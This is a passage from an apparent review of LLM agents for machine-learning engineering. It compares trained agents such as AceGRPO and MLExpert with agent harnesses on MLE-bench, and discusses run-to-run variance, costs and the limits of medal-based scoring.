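Liu and colleagues tested ML-Agent on three of its training tasks and ten unseen tasks from MLE-bench. They measured each agent's percentage improvement over the score of its starting script, so the result depends partly on how weak that script is. ML-Agent improved the score by 16.4% on average, compared with 1.4% for the untrained model in its best harness and 20.95% for GPT-5 with AIDE. An ML-Agent run cost less than a cent.

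On the ten unseen tasks alone, the two agents had similar average gains, 15.9% for ML-Agent and 16.5% for GPT-5 with AIDE. But two of those tasks, detecting whale calls and cleaning up scanned documents, account for 79% of ML-Agent's total gain. On the other eight, ML-Agent gained 4.2% on average, compared with 7.6% for GPT-5 with AIDE. Some of what ML-Agent learned did carry over to new tasks, but most of the gains were small.

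Removing parts of the method made the results on unseen tasks much worse.

| Version of ML-Agent | Average gain, 3 training tasks | Average gain, 10 unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 18.0% | 15.9% |
| Without fine-tuning on varied runs | −0.7% | −6.2% |
| Reinforcement learning on whole runs | 10.7% | 2.9% |
| Without the three-case reward | 9.8% | −1.7% |

Training on single steps worked better here than training on whole runs, despite the borrowed states. However, both versions made the same small number of updates, and training on whole runs might need more. In another test, reinforcement learning started from Qwen's standard instruction-following model, without the fine-tuning. The resulting model gained about 13% on the training tasks but lost about 12% on the unseen ones, a loss that testing only on the training tasks would have missed.

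The average gain on unseen tasks rose with the number of tasks used for reinforcement learning, from roughly 0% with none to roughly 3% with three, 6% with six and 16% with nine. The model trained on none had only imitated the recorded runs, so imitation by itself hardly transferred. Much of the last increase could come from a breakthrough on the whale task, which alone contributes 7.3 of the final 15.9 points.

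### An adaptive curriculum on 134 competitions

Nine tasks are few, and preparing more takes work. In *MLE-Dojo*, Qiang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) packaged more than 200 Kaggle competitions as training environments. They took 68 from MLE-bench and 74 from the DSBench benchmark, collected 75 more from Kaggle, and removed duplicates. Each environment has a task description, data split into training and test parts, a grading program and a copy of the human leaderboard. An agent can request information, run code, receive a score and review its history.

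Qiang and colleagues assign 150 tasks to training and 50 to evaluation. The evaluation set is too small to hold all 68 MLE-bench tasks, so a model trained on the training set would have seen some of them. *AceGRPO*, whose team includes ML-Agent's lead author, therefore removes all 68 and trains on the remaining 134.

This approach trains on single steps, as ML-Agent does, but starts them from the model's own states instead of the expert's. The harness runs each script the model writes and stores the outcome as a new starting point, so one resource-intensive run provides both a reward and a state to practise on. From these states, the model practises debugging scripts that crashed and improving those that worked.

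The underlying algorithm, GRPO, has the model write eight scripts from the same state and compares each script's reward with the average of the eight. If all eight crash, or all do equally well, the comparison teaches the model nothing. *AceGRPO* therefore gives each state a "learnability potential", in essence

$$P(s) = \sigma\,(1 - \mu)$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the eight rewards. If half the scripts earn 0.2 and half earn 0.8, the mean is 0.5, the standard deviation is 0.3 and the potential is 0.15. If half earn 0.8 and half earn 1.0, the potential is only 0.01, because there is little left to gain. Eight crashes give zero. Once the store of states is full, the sampler picks a state with potential 0.15 about 4.5 times as often as one with potential zero. It also avoids states it has used recently.

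The reward is a weighted sum of the share of human contestants the script beats (70%) and the fraction it closes of the gap between the previous share and 100% (30%). For example, a script that raises the share from 60% to 80% closes half the gap, so it earns $0.7 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.71$.

The developers trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model for two days on 16 H200 GPUs and used 80 smaller GPUs to run the scripts. They then tested it on MLE-bench Lite with 12 hours per task.

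| Training | Any-medal rate | Gain in percentage points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.3% | – | – |
| Imitation of successful scripts | 36.4% | 9.1 | 33% |
| Plain GRPO | 34.8% | 7.6 | 28% |
| AceGRPO without the growing store of states | 45.5% | 18.2 | 67% |
| AceGRPO without adaptive sampling | 42.7% | 15.5 | 57% |
| AceGRPO | 51.5% | 24.2 | 89% |

Over three runs of 22 competitions, the model's medal count rose from 18 to 34, which is good evidence of transfer to unseen competitions. The value of each component is less certain, because the store of states accounts for only four of those medals and the full version's medal rate had a standard deviation of 8.6 points between runs.

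Part of the improvement came from better first attempts. The untrained model needed 18.5 steps on average to produce a valid submission, and the trained one needed 3.7. Training also raised the medal rate of the first valid submission from 10.7% to 27.3%, about as high as the untrained model's final rate. The trained model then kept improving throughout the 12 hours, while the untrained one mostly stopped improving after six.

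### Synthetic tasks that run in seconds

Zhou and colleagues at Meta made the tasks themselves faster to run. They argue that dataset size causes most of the delay. Cutting down a real competition's data would change its test set and make the human medal thresholds meaningless, so they built new tasks from scratch.

The synthetic tasks derive from 60 MLE-bench tasks, none of them in MLE-bench Lite. One LLM agent reduces a task to its abstract structure, moves it to a different field and invents a rule that links the inputs to the labels. A second writes code to generate the data and runs several simple models on it to set medal thresholds. A third writes the grading program, and a fourth writes the task description. For example, a competition to identify animals in camera-trap photographs became a task about road damage in blurred pictures from a moving vehicle. It has 147 artificial images,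 with damage severity set by a rule based on edges and contrast.

This process produced 848 training tasks with 50 to 200 samples each. Average execution time fell from 196 seconds to 14, so four attempts of 20 scripts each now take about 19 minutes. That is fast enough to train the model on whole runs, in which it has to work with the results of its own earlier steps.

A run can earn up to one point: 0.3 for a valid submission, 0.1 for correct formatting, 0.1 for beating the median threshold, 0.2 for bronze, another 0.2 for silver and another 0.1 for gold. When Zhou and colleagues rewarded only formatting and gold, the largest model won half as many medals, probably because it won gold too rarely to learn from that reward.

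The reported relative gains range from 20.3% to 66.9% over models trained to imitate Claude Sonnet 4.5's work on the 60 original tasks. The benchmark has only 22 competitions, so these gains amount to very few additional medals.

| Qwen3 model | Untrained | Imitation of Claude | Synthetic tasks (SandMLE) | Gain over imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 13.6% (3 medals) | 13.6% (3) | 22.7% (5) | 9.1 points, or 67% |
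| 14B | 18.2% (4) | 18.2% (4) | 22.7% (5) | 4.5 points, or 25% |
| 30B | 13.6% (3) | 22.7% (5) | 27.3% (6) | 4.5 points, or 20% |

One extra medal is weak evidence about any single model, though all three models improved. The results in other harnesses were mixed. With AIDE, the 30B model won three medals both before and after training, while with a harness called AIRA it went from four to six. On 62 MLE-Dojo tasks, training raised the 30B model's average score relative to human contestants from 29 to 39 out of 100 in one harness and from 26 to 29 with AIDE.

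The main tests may also have been easier than standard MLE-bench runs. The agent's prompt includes instructions to grade its submission with a "Score" tool and keep refining until the score is satisfactory, and its example is a competition from Lite. If the tool was active during the tests, the agents received scores on the hidden test set. This would affect both trained and untrained models, so it matters more for the absolute medal rates than for the gains from training.

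Small datasets also limit what a model can learn. During training, every script had to finish within 90 seconds, so a script that needed an hour to train a large network could never earn a reward. The 134 real competitions used to train AceGRPO take longer to run but are more like the test tasks. AceGRPO's result is stronger, but the medal rates alone don't show which training method is better. The two projects used different harnesses, and their 30B models started at 27.3% and 13.6% before training.

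### MLExpert

*MLExpert* (2026) reports the largest gain among these models. Du, Shi and colleagues started with a 35-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.6 and released their model in October 2026. They built an automatic pipeline that turns old Kaggle competitions into training tasks, and kept 154 tasks after a manual review. They added 134 tasks from MLE-Dojo and a set of scientific tasks based on 164 papers from Nature-family journals. They excluded tasks that overlapped with MLE-bench or with NatureBench, a benchmark of scientific tasks.

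Training had three stages. The model first imitated general coding work, then 636 runs by GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.8-Max on the machine-learning and scientific tasks. If a run became clearly worse after its best submission, Du and colleagues removed most of what followed so that the model would not imitate the decline.

The third stage was reinforcement learning on "windows". A window contains everything the model does between one experimental result and the next, such as studying the errors, changing the code and starting a new experiment. All these actions share one reward. A window is longer than ML-Agent's single step but much shorter than a whole run, and it begins from the model's own history.

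The reward is −1 for a crash, −0.6 for a run without a gradable submission, −0.4 for a score below bronze, 1 for bronze or silver and 2 for gold. The reward rises by 0.2 if the score is better than the previous one and falls by 0.2 if it is worse, so an improvement that stays below bronze still gets −0.2. The reward is thus based largely on medals, which are also the measure in the final test.

| Stage | Any-medal rate on Lite | Points added |
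|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen3.6 | 37.9% | – |
| After general coding runs | 47.0% | 9.1 |
| After machine-learning and scientific runs | 62.1% | 15.2 |
| After reinforcement learning | 72.7% | 10.6 |

The total gain is 34.8 points, a relative increase of 92%. About 24 points came from imitating other models and 11 from the model's own experiments, so only the last stage is learning-based in the strict sense. Reinforcement learning did not always help, since two methods that are more standard started from the same 62.1% and fell to 56.1% and 60.6%.

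Two other models of the same size had medal rates of 39.4% and 47.0% in the same harness. Among larger models, GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and GPT-5.5 matched MLExpert's 72.7%, and GPT-5.6 Sol reached 77.3%, a difference of one medal. Each larger model had only one run, so their ranking is not reliable. The comparison includes no GPT-6 model. MLExpert won gold in 50.0% of its runs, compared with 63.6% for Kimi K3. In Claude Code, a harness it had not trained in, MLExpert won medals in 69.7% of runs, compared with 42.4% for the untrained model.

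*Frontis-MA1* (2026), from the company Frontis.AI and Tsinghua University, started from the same Qwen3.6 model but used far more tasks. Most of its 5,758 tasks were converted automatically from Kaggle datasets and competitions, again excluding those in MLE-bench. The medal rate on Lite rose from 39.4% to 60.6%, a gain of 21.2 points, or 54%. ML-Agent's results suggested that more tasks lead to more transfer, but the number of tasks is evidently not the only factor. Frontis-MA1 also ran on a much weaker GPU than MLExpert, which may have lowered its final score.

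*Sage-A1.5* (2026), a later paper from the Shanghai laboratory behind MLExpert, describes a general-purpose agent model that uses the same task pipeline and windows and is also trained in software engineering, web research and science.

### How far "unseen" reaches

A model trained on some Kaggle competitions and tested on others gets new data in a familiar format. It can win more medals by learning to save its predictions correctly, hold out validation data, and start with boosted trees for tables and a pretrained network for images. These practices would also help with a new taxi dataset if someone had already prepared it in the same way.

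As with prepared libraries, removing the test competitions from the training set can leave related ones behind. For example, MLE-bench Lite includes two editions of Kaggle's monthly Tabular Playground series, and the other months could remain in the training set. The 60 original tasks behind SandMLE cover all of MLE-bench outside Lite, plus the seven development tasks, so they include the 2021 edition of Plant Pathology, while the 2020 edition is in the test set. This overlap is probably harmless because the synthetic versions change the subject and the data, but it means some test tasks may be only partly unseen.

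Two of the projects ran tests outside Kaggle. The tasks were different, but each still had a fixed problem and a score to improve.

| Test | Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| NatureBench Lite, published result matched | Frontis-MA1 | 5 of 10 tasks | 7 of 10 |
| NatureBench Lite, published result matched | MLExpert | 4 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| NatureBench Lite, published result beaten by over 10% | MLExpert | 0 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
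| Program for solving mathematics problems, accuracy | MLExpert | 23.3% | 43.7% |
| MLS-Bench-Lite, average score on 12 selected tasks | MLExpert | 0.322 | 0.425 |

NatureBench gives an agent the data from a published scientific study and hides the study's method. MLExpert improved more on NatureBench than Frontis-MA1 did, but MLExpert had trained on tasks built the same way from other papers. About 97% of Frontis-MA1's training tasks came from Kaggle, so its result is a better test of transfer to a new format. Its gain was two more tasks out of ten, and *Frontis-MA1* warns against drawing broad conclusions from so small a set.

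Medals also did not predict success on NatureBench very well. Nex-N2.5-mini, which is the same size as MLExpert, won medals only about half as often in Claude Code, but it matched the published result on eight NatureBench tasks, compared with seven for MLExpert. However, MLExpert beat the published result by a wide margin on five tasks, compared with two for Nex-N2.5-mini.

The mathematics test is the furthest from Kaggle, because the agent does not train a model. It writes a program that solves problems from AIME, an American school mathematics competition, by calling the small model GPT-4.1-nano up to ten times per problem. The agent developed its program on the 2025 problems, and Du and colleagues tested it on those from 2023, 2024 and 2026. The untrained model's program scored 23.3%, barely above the 20.0% scored by the starting program, which made a single call. MLExpert's program scored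 43.7%, with improvements in all three years. Most of the gain came from imitation, since the model had already reached 38.1% before reinforcement learning.

In MLS-Bench-Lite, the agent replaces one component of a fixed research program, such as its clustering algorithm. MLExpert scored higher than the untrained model on ten of the 12 tasks, the same on one and lower on one, a forecasting task. Four tasks accounted for 87% of the total gain. The largest gain was in working out cause and effect from data, where the score rose from zero to 0.37. On several other tasks, including robotics and predicting the effects of mutations, it rose by only about 0.01.

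## Comparing the two kinds of agent under equal conditions

MLExpert and its untrained backbone ran in the same harness on the same competitions, so training probably explains the gap between them. Comparing training with retrieval is harder because different teams built the agents and tested them differently. Two rows of the MLE-bench leaderboard show the problem.

| | MLE-STAR-Pro-1.0 | ML-Master 2.0 |
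|---|---|---|
| Distinctive source of ideas | Web search, as in the original MLE-STAR | Lessons from its own earlier runs |
| Backbone | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale |
| Time per competition | 12 hours | 24 hours |
| Any-medal rate, all 75 tasks | 38.7% | 56.4% |

The agent that learns from its own experience had a medal rate 18 percentage points higher than the one that searches the web, but running time alone could account for about half of that difference. PiEvolve, another agent on the leaderboard, used the same models in both of its entries and earned medals in 52.0% of runs with 12 hours per competition and 61.3% with 24 hours.

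Results also depend on the backbone model. R&D-Agent's medal rate rose from 22.4% with o1-preview to 35.1% with GPT-5, in half the time, although its developers may also have changed the harness in between. Chan and colleagues ask teams to report any departure from the standard hardware, but the leaderboard has no column for such departures or for web access. They also ask for at least three runs per competition, but some entries are missing runs, which count as failures.

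### A controlled test of harnesses

Brilliantov and colleagues removed most of these differences by giving every agent one A100 GPU, 12 processor cores and 144 GB of memory, and by using the same backbone and time limit within each comparison. They first added the usual parts of a harness one at a time, mostly with GLM 5.2 as the backbone.

The comparison began with two simple agents, each given six hours per task. In the chat version, the model received the task description and a summary of the data, and had to write a complete script in one reply. The harness ran the script and returned any error message, repeating this until the script worked. In the coding-agent version, the model could open files and run commands itself. On the taxi task, it could therefore count the rides with impossible coordinates before choosing how to handle them. The chat version's script might reveal those rides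 only by crashing.

Direct access to files and code execution made the largest difference in the study, and it helped the two strongest backbones, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3, most clearly. The later changes helped much less or made results worse. The table shows their effects with GLM 5.2 and 24 hours per task.

| Change to the agent | Effect on any-medal rate, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Balance promising and neglected scripts, instead of always revising the latest | +1.1 | −5.7 to +8.0 |
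| Work in one long session, instead of many short ones that revise the best script | +6.6 | +0.5 to +12.8 |
| Encourage the agent to delegate work to helpers | −10.5 | −22.0 to +1.0 |
| Run three agents at once on the same machine | −3.3 | −14.9 to +8.2 |
| Run three agents at once and let them exchange messages | −22.4 | −33.7 to −10.8 |
| Send reminders of the elapsed time | −10.6 | −17.9 to −3.7 |

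Brilliantov and colleagues conclude that nothing beyond the coding environment significantly improved performance. This conclusion would be more exact if it were limited to added components, because moving to one long session raised the medal rate by letting the model make decisions that the harness had made before. The resulting agent, Malena, has a few tools for registering submissions, checking the time and running jobs in the background.

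Malena was compared with four published harnesses on 30 MLE-bench tasks, of which five are low complexity, 21 medium and four high. Among these harnesses, AiScientist works through one main conversation and keeps its records in files, while Arbor has a coordinator that maintains a tree of ideas for other agents to test.

| Backbone | Malena | Arbor | AiScientist | MLEvolve | ScienceFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
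| Kimi K3 | 60.0% | 60.0% | 52.2% | 50.0% | – |
| GLM 5.2 | 62.5% | 45.8% | 47.1% | 39.2% | 24.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 44.4% | 50.0% | 45.6% | 26.7% | 34.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 17.8% | – | 20.0% | 22.2% | – |

With GLM 5.2, the plain session led the best published harness by 15.4 points, with a higher medal rate on 12 competitions and a lower one on one. With Kimi K3, however, Malena and Arbor won the same number of medals, and with DeepSeek V4 Flash, Arbor was ahead, though not significantly. A plain session is therefore a strong default for a capable model, but the size of its advantage depends on the model.

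Gemma 4 31B, the weakest backbone, may still benefit from hand-built structure. With MLEvolve it beat 42.9% of human contestants on average, compared with 32.4% in Malena. The difference in medals was too small to be reliable. A weak model may be less able to plan a day's work by itself, and Gemma's smaller context window may have made it lose details during a long session.

### Limits of the harness comparison

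Brilliantov and colleagues acknowledge that the backbone models may have been trained on material from these public competitions, that three or four runs per task leave wide uncertainty intervals, and that they tested few ways of coordinating several agents. They also knew their own agent better than the others. To reduce this advantage, they fixed bugs in two of the other harnesses and tried alternative settings in three.

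In one of those trials, MLEvolve used DeepSeek V4 Flash on ten tasks. It won no medals at maximum reasoning effort, but at medium effort it won medals in 25% of runs, because shorter reasoning left time for about 63 scripts per run instead of 19. The researchers used medium effort in their main comparison, but they could not test every setting of every harness.

ScienceFlow's medal rate of 34.4% also looks surprisingly low. The rates its developers reported for the three difficulty classes, with a similar backbone, would imply about 72% on this mix of tasks. The chosen tasks may be harder than others in their class, Brilliantov and colleagues had repaired three that exposed test labels, and the hardware differed. Still, with a gap this large, it is hard to know whether the test shows ScienceFlow at its best.

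The opposite problem arises when developers test their own harness. *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (2026) introduced AiScientist and reports that it beat the strongest matched baseline by 16.7 points on MLE-bench Lite with GLM-5, an earlier model in the same family. A test by a team that developed none of the agents would be more convincing than either result.

### What the comparison says about retrieval

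The study is relevant to harness design but only indirectly to retrieval. None of its main comparisons tested agents with and without access to papers or past solutions. Brilliantov and colleagues do not say whether the agents had web access. Malena could run Python, which can download pages if the machine has a connection. It also used public pretrained models, so it must have had either some network connection or stored copies of the models.

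Only one lookup tool was tested separately, a search of Hugging Face, a website that hosts pretrained models. When it was added to the short coding sessions with GLM 5.2, the average share of human contestants beaten rose from 55.2% to 57.1%, a barely significant difference, and the medal rate rose by two points, which was not statistically significant. The tool made no clear difference with a preview version of DeepSeek V4 Pro. Pretrained models are only a small part of what MLE-STAR or AutoMind looks up, so these results are weak evidence about retrieval in general.

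Malena also gained nothing measurable from eight short guides to machine-learning strategy, such as when to abandon an approach that has stopped improving. The insights that Jin and colleagues distilled from related competitions, however, clearly improved results with the same backbone model. *Automating ML for Science* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) raised Claude Opus 4.6's average improvement over published scientific models from 10.4% to 20.1% by adding guides to generating ideas and managing experiments, along with scheduled checklists. Advice probably helps most when it leads the model to do something it would not have done anyway.

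### Whether frontier backbones are already learning-based

Brilliantov and colleagues suggest that training has replaced much of the harness, the outer program that controls when a model debugs and what it tries next. Developers increasingly train models inside a coding-agent loop and reward them for planning, running code and fixing errors over many turns. Models trained this way may not need that outside control.

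Brilliantov and colleagues draw their evidence from the DeepSeek V4 family. The preview models did about equally well in the chat and coding-agent versions, while the final models did clearly better as coding agents. The final models had similar base models to the previews but much more coding-agent training. This fits the explanation, which they present as a hypothesis, though the two releases could differ in other ways.

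MLExpert's first training stage is a more direct test. Training the backbone to imitate general coding work raised its medal rate by about nine percentage points before it had trained on any of the machine-learning tasks. But this was only six more medals in 66 runs, and Du and colleagues report a standard error of 5.5 points for the untrained model alone. The model also learned only by imitating other models in this stage.

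Reinforcement learning on a model's own coding attempts counts as learning-based in the strict sense. By that standard, an agent that copies every idea from the web would still be learning-based if its underlying model had such training, so the label would no longer separate the two approaches. It is more useful to name the tasks a model trained on and measure the change from a stated starting point. A model may learn to debug by repairing software, and practice on Kaggle competitions may also teach it which methods tend to win. Outsiders often cannot tell whether a closed model's training included both kinds of practice.

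### How much identical runs differ

Even a perfectly matched comparison can give the wrong answer if it has too few runs. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) paired three coding harnesses with two models and ran each of the six pairings 52 times. The task was to improve a script that predicts whether a flight will leave at least 15 minutes late. They scored the scripts on a million hidden flights using AUC, the chance that a script ranks a late flight above an on-time one.

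The typical standard deviation between runs of one pairing was 0.0107, more than the 0.0095 between the best and worst pairings' averages. When they compared two pairings on the same model by the averages of three runs each, the weaker pairing came out ahead in 28% to 44% of the possible draws. They estimate the number of runs needed for each agent as

$$n \approx \frac{16\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

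where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs and $\delta$ is the difference to detect. This gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. With $\sigma = 0.0104$, a difference of 0.0039 between two harnesses needs about 113 runs of each, while the gain of 0.0091 from a larger model needs only 21.

A benchmark's overall score is less noisy when it has many tasks, because good and bad luck partly cancel. In *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests agents on making programs faster, the same agent's reward on the same task varied by 7 to 13 points on average, but its overall score varied by only 0.6 to 3.9. The same two agents came first and second in all three rounds. Some noise remains even on large benchmarks. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) found that single-run scores on 500 software tasks varied by 2.2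 to 6.0 points between runs.

MLE-bench Lite has 22 tasks. Suppose that two equally good agents always win medals on a third of them, never on another third, and half the time on the rest. With three runs per task, their measured medal rates could easily differ by up to 10 percentage points through luck alone. On the full MLE-bench, which has 75 tasks, they could differ by up to about 5 points.

Three runs are therefore enough to establish that MLExpert improved on its backbone, but not to rank agents a few points apart. AiScientist's reported lead of 4.5 points with Gemini 3 Flash, for example, amounts to three medals in 66 runs. *Beyond Solution-Centric Search* (2026) introduces a harness called Iris and tests how much its parts contribute with even fewer runs, one on each of 15 competitions, so one medal changes the score by 6.7 points.

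Brilliantov and colleagues calculate their intervals by resampling runs while keeping the tasks fixed, so the intervals show how much the results would vary if the same 30 competitions were repeated. Estimating how an agent would do on new datasets requires more competitions rather than more runs on these 30.

Trained agents also vary because repeating the training can produce a different model. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) reports three nearly identical reinforcement-learning runs of an 8-billion-parameter model. The three resulting models' average scores differed by up to 1.6 points on one set of tests and 2.0 on another. These differences are small, but they come from one training method. Du and colleagues evaluated MLExpert three times but do not report training it more than once.

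### The missing experiment

A direct comparison would use four agents built from the same backbone and tested on the same tasks, with the same harness and hardware. The table entries stand for the agents' average scores.

| | Without retrieval | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Backbone as released | $M_{00}$ | $M_{01}$ |
| Backbone with further training on machine-learning tasks | $M_{10}$ | $M_{11}$ |

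For the released backbone, retrieval is worth $M_{01} - M_{00}$ and training is worth $M_{10} - M_{00}$. The four scores together also show whether the two help each other:

$$I = (M_{11} - M_{10}) - (M_{01} - M_{00})$$

Suppose the released backbone wins medals in 40% of runs, retrieval raises this to 55% and training raises it to 60%. If the agent with both reaches 75%, $I$ is zero and the gains add up. If it reaches only 62%, $I$ is −13 points, and the model probably learned in training much of what it would otherwise retrieve. A positive $I$ could mean training made the model better at using what it retrieves. Because $I$ depends on four noisy averages, detecting a nonzero $I$ takes about twice as many runs per agent as detecting an equally large difference between two agents.

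No published study appears to have tested all four combinations of training and outside advice. Jin and colleagues compared a fixed backbone with and without outside advice, and the MLExpert experiments compared a backbone before and after training. The two used different models and competitions, so their gains cannot be combined into one table.

*OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of 26 engineering tasks, has a good design for the retrieval half of the comparison. Five models attempt each task eight times with web access and eight times without, with the same budget and otherwise identical instructions. The search tool uses a stored copy of the web from 1 October 2026, so no run can find later pages.

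Access to sources does not guarantee that an agent uses them. In *When AI Designs AI* (2026), agents opened only 5.4% of the human-written references they were given. Providing the references improved performance in 20 comparisons, reduced it in 15 and left it unchanged in one. Researchers who record only whether retrieval was available could wrongly conclude that sources don't help, when the agents had not opened them. The trained model may also ignore the search tool unless it has practised using it. A fair test might therefore need a fifth agent that trains with retrieval switched on.

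The tasks must also be new. *Into the Unknown* (2026) uses follow-up questions to published research, and the original authors confirmed that they knew of no published answers. Agents can then use the internet freely without finding the solution there. For machine-learning engineering, a company could supply a private dataset and keep some of the labels hidden.

*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) tests the effect of memory, but not of training. It compares five agents on nine families of related tasks, with and without information carried over from earlier tasks. On average, the agents with this information found stronger solutions sooner. Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 both kept a substantial advantage under stricter controls and ended with substantially better results.

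### Counting training and solving costs

The four agents would also differ in cost. If an agent has a one-time cost $C$, for training or for building a library, and each task then costs $c$ to solve, its average cost over $n$ tasks is

$$\bar{c}(n) = \frac{C}{n} + c$$

AceGRPO's training used 96 GPUs over two days. If all of them ran throughout, that comes to 4,608 GPU-hours, enough for 384 twelve-hour runs on a single GPU. Training therefore adds about 209 GPU-hours per task if it is spread over the 22 competitions of MLE-bench Lite, but less than half a GPU-hour per task if it is spread over 10,000 tasks. It makes more sense for a company with many similar problems than for one with a single dataset.

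The one-time computing total should also include the teacher models' work in producing the 636 runs that MLExpert imitated, and any runs that Du and colleagues discarded. Du and colleagues do not give a total for either the teachers or the training. For the retrieval approach, Jin and colleagues' whole set of insights cost only $903.

The cost of solving a task can differ widely between agents that use the same model. With GLM 5.2, Brilliantov and colleagues estimate model fees of about $12 for a Malena run and $2 for an AiScientist run. Malena's fees are higher mainly because it sends its whole growing session back to the model at every turn. Renting the GPU for 24 hours adds $24 to $85 to either run, so the total costs are proportionally much closer. The flight-delay task needed no GPU, and the choice of harness had a far larger effect on its total cost. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka estimate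 8 cents per run with a harness called pi and $1.86 with Claude Code on the same model. The difference is mostly because the provider could reuse more of pi's repeated text at a discount.

Giving every agent one attempt doesn't account for the extra attempts a cheaper agent could make for the same money. On the flight-delay task, keeping the best rule-following attempt out of three raised the median AUC by 0.0081, while switching to a larger model raised the average AUC by 0.0091. If an untrained agent with web access costs a third as much per task as a trained one, a comparison at equal cost should give it three attempts and let it choose among them by validation score.

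## What a medal on a past competition measures

MLE-bench awards medals by comparing an agent's score with human scores that are often years old and usually come from different test rows. The agent's score also depends partly on luck in choosing its final script. Several of the competitions have faults that can make a medal much easier to win.

### Old leaderboards and new test rows

MLE-bench Lite includes a 2013 competition on detecting whale calls, held two years before ResNet appeared. An agent that enters it now can start from a pretrained network that nobody had in 2013, so its medal is weak evidence of how it would rank against people with the same tools.

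Chan and colleagues report that o1-preview with AIDE won an average of seven gold medals, two more than Kaggle's Grandmaster rank requires, and they mention the newer technology as a caveat.

Other differences favour the humans. Contestants usually had weeks or months and could see their public scores. The new test sets also usually leave the agent with a tenth less training data. Whether the differences favour agents or humans overall is unclear and probably depends on the age of the competition.

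The new test rows also add some luck. On Kaggle, every contestant is scored on the same rows, so an easy set raises all the scores and hardly changes the ranking. On MLE-bench, the medal thresholds usually come from the old rows and the agent's score from the new ones, so an easy new set raises the agent's score but not the thresholds.

Suppose the bronze threshold is an accuracy of 96% and each test set has 100,000 rows. The standard error of an accuracy $p$ measured on $n$ rows is

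$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

which is about 0.06 percentage points for each test set and 0.09 for the difference between them. An agent exactly as good as the last bronze team could easily finish 0.09 points above or below the threshold by chance. In most competitions such a small difference would rarely matter.

### Crowded leaderboards

In some competitions, a small difference in score can decide the medal. MLE-bench's maintainers warn that the top and median scores are almost the same in three competitions, one on toxic comments and two from the Tabular Playground series. All three are in MLE-bench Lite, where they account for up to 13.6 percentage points of the any-medal rate.

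In this invented example, two agents enter three crowded competitions and one ordinary one, all scored by accuracy.

| Competition | Bronze threshold | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowded, first | 96.10% | 96.09% | 96.11% |
| Crowded, second | 88.70% | 88.69% | 88.71% |
| Crowded, third | 98.50% | 98.49% | 98.51% |
| Ordinary | 75.00% | 79.00% | 60.00% |
| Any-medal rate | | 25% | 75% |

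Agent B has three times the medal rate of Agent A because it leads by 0.02 points in each of three competitions. Most users would prefer Agent A because its accuracy in the ordinary competition is 19 points higher, but that lead earns it only one medal.

Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, therefore use percentile rank as their main measure. For an agent that would finish at rank $R$ among $N$ entries, it is

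$$P = 100 \times \frac{N-R}{N-1}$$

If an agent moves from the 5th percentile to the 55th on a hard task, its percentile rank rises by 50 points but its medal rate doesn't change. The two measures can also rank agents in different orders. The table compares AIRA2, an agent from Meta, with a competitor, CobraAgent, on 30 MLE-bench tasks after 24 hours.

| Agent | Average percentile rank | Any medal | Silver or gold | Gold |
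|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIRA2 with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.5 | 72.2% | 65.6% | 41.1% |
| CobraAgent | 72.7 | 78.9% | 53.3% | 16.7% |

CobraAgent won more medals than AIRA2, but a third of them were bronze, and AIRA2 won far more golds. AIRA2 used eight GPUs and CobraAgent only one, so this is not a fair comparison of the two designs. Percentile rank does not solve the problem of crowding, because when the median and the top score are almost equal, a tiny improvement can raise an agent by dozens of percentile points. Raw scores would show how small the improvement was, but they use a different metric in each competition and cannot simply be averaged.

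### How luck affects the choice of a script

Before anyone grades the agent, it has to choose which of its scripts to submit. Suppose it has written $K$ scripts, and script $i$ has a true accuracy $\theta_i$, meaning the accuracy it would reach on an unlimited supply of new data. Its validation score is

$$V_i = \theta_i + \varepsilon_i$$

where $\varepsilon_i$ is luck. Suppose also that the true accuracies follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\tau$, and that the luck is independent for each script, with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. If the agent submits the script with the highest validation score, the true accuracy of that script is on average

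$$\mu + \frac{\tau^2}{\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2}}\, m_K$$

where $m_K$ is the average highest value among $K$ draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 1.54 for ten draws, 2.51 for a hundred and 3.24 for a thousand. The truly best script has an average accuracy of $\mu + \tau\, m_K$, which is always higher.

The table uses a mean accuracy of 80% and sets both $\tau$ and $\sigma$ to one percentage point. A validation set of 1,600 rows produces about that much luck. In the last column, one script in a hundred has a bug that makes its validation score 99%, although its true accuracy is 70%.

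| Scripts tried | Validation score of the chosen script | Its true accuracy | True accuracy of the best script | True accuracy of the chosen script, with bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82.2% | 81.1% | 81.5% | 80.0% |
| 100 | 83.5% | 81.8% | 82.5% | 74.3% |
| 1,000 | 84.6% | 82.3% | 83.2% | 70.0% |

Without bugs, half of the chosen script's apparent lead over the average is luck. After the agent has tried a hundred scripts, the one it chooses appears to have an accuracy of 83.5% but actually gets 81.8%, while another script it tried would have reached 82.5%. The result is still better than after ten scripts. Luck alone makes a long search look more productive than it is, but searching longer doesn't make the result worse on average.

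Bugs have a different effect, because a script with a false score of 99% ranks above every correctly scored one. The longer the agent searches, the more likely it is to write such a script, so the true accuracy of the script it chooses falls.

### What happened in AIRA-dojo

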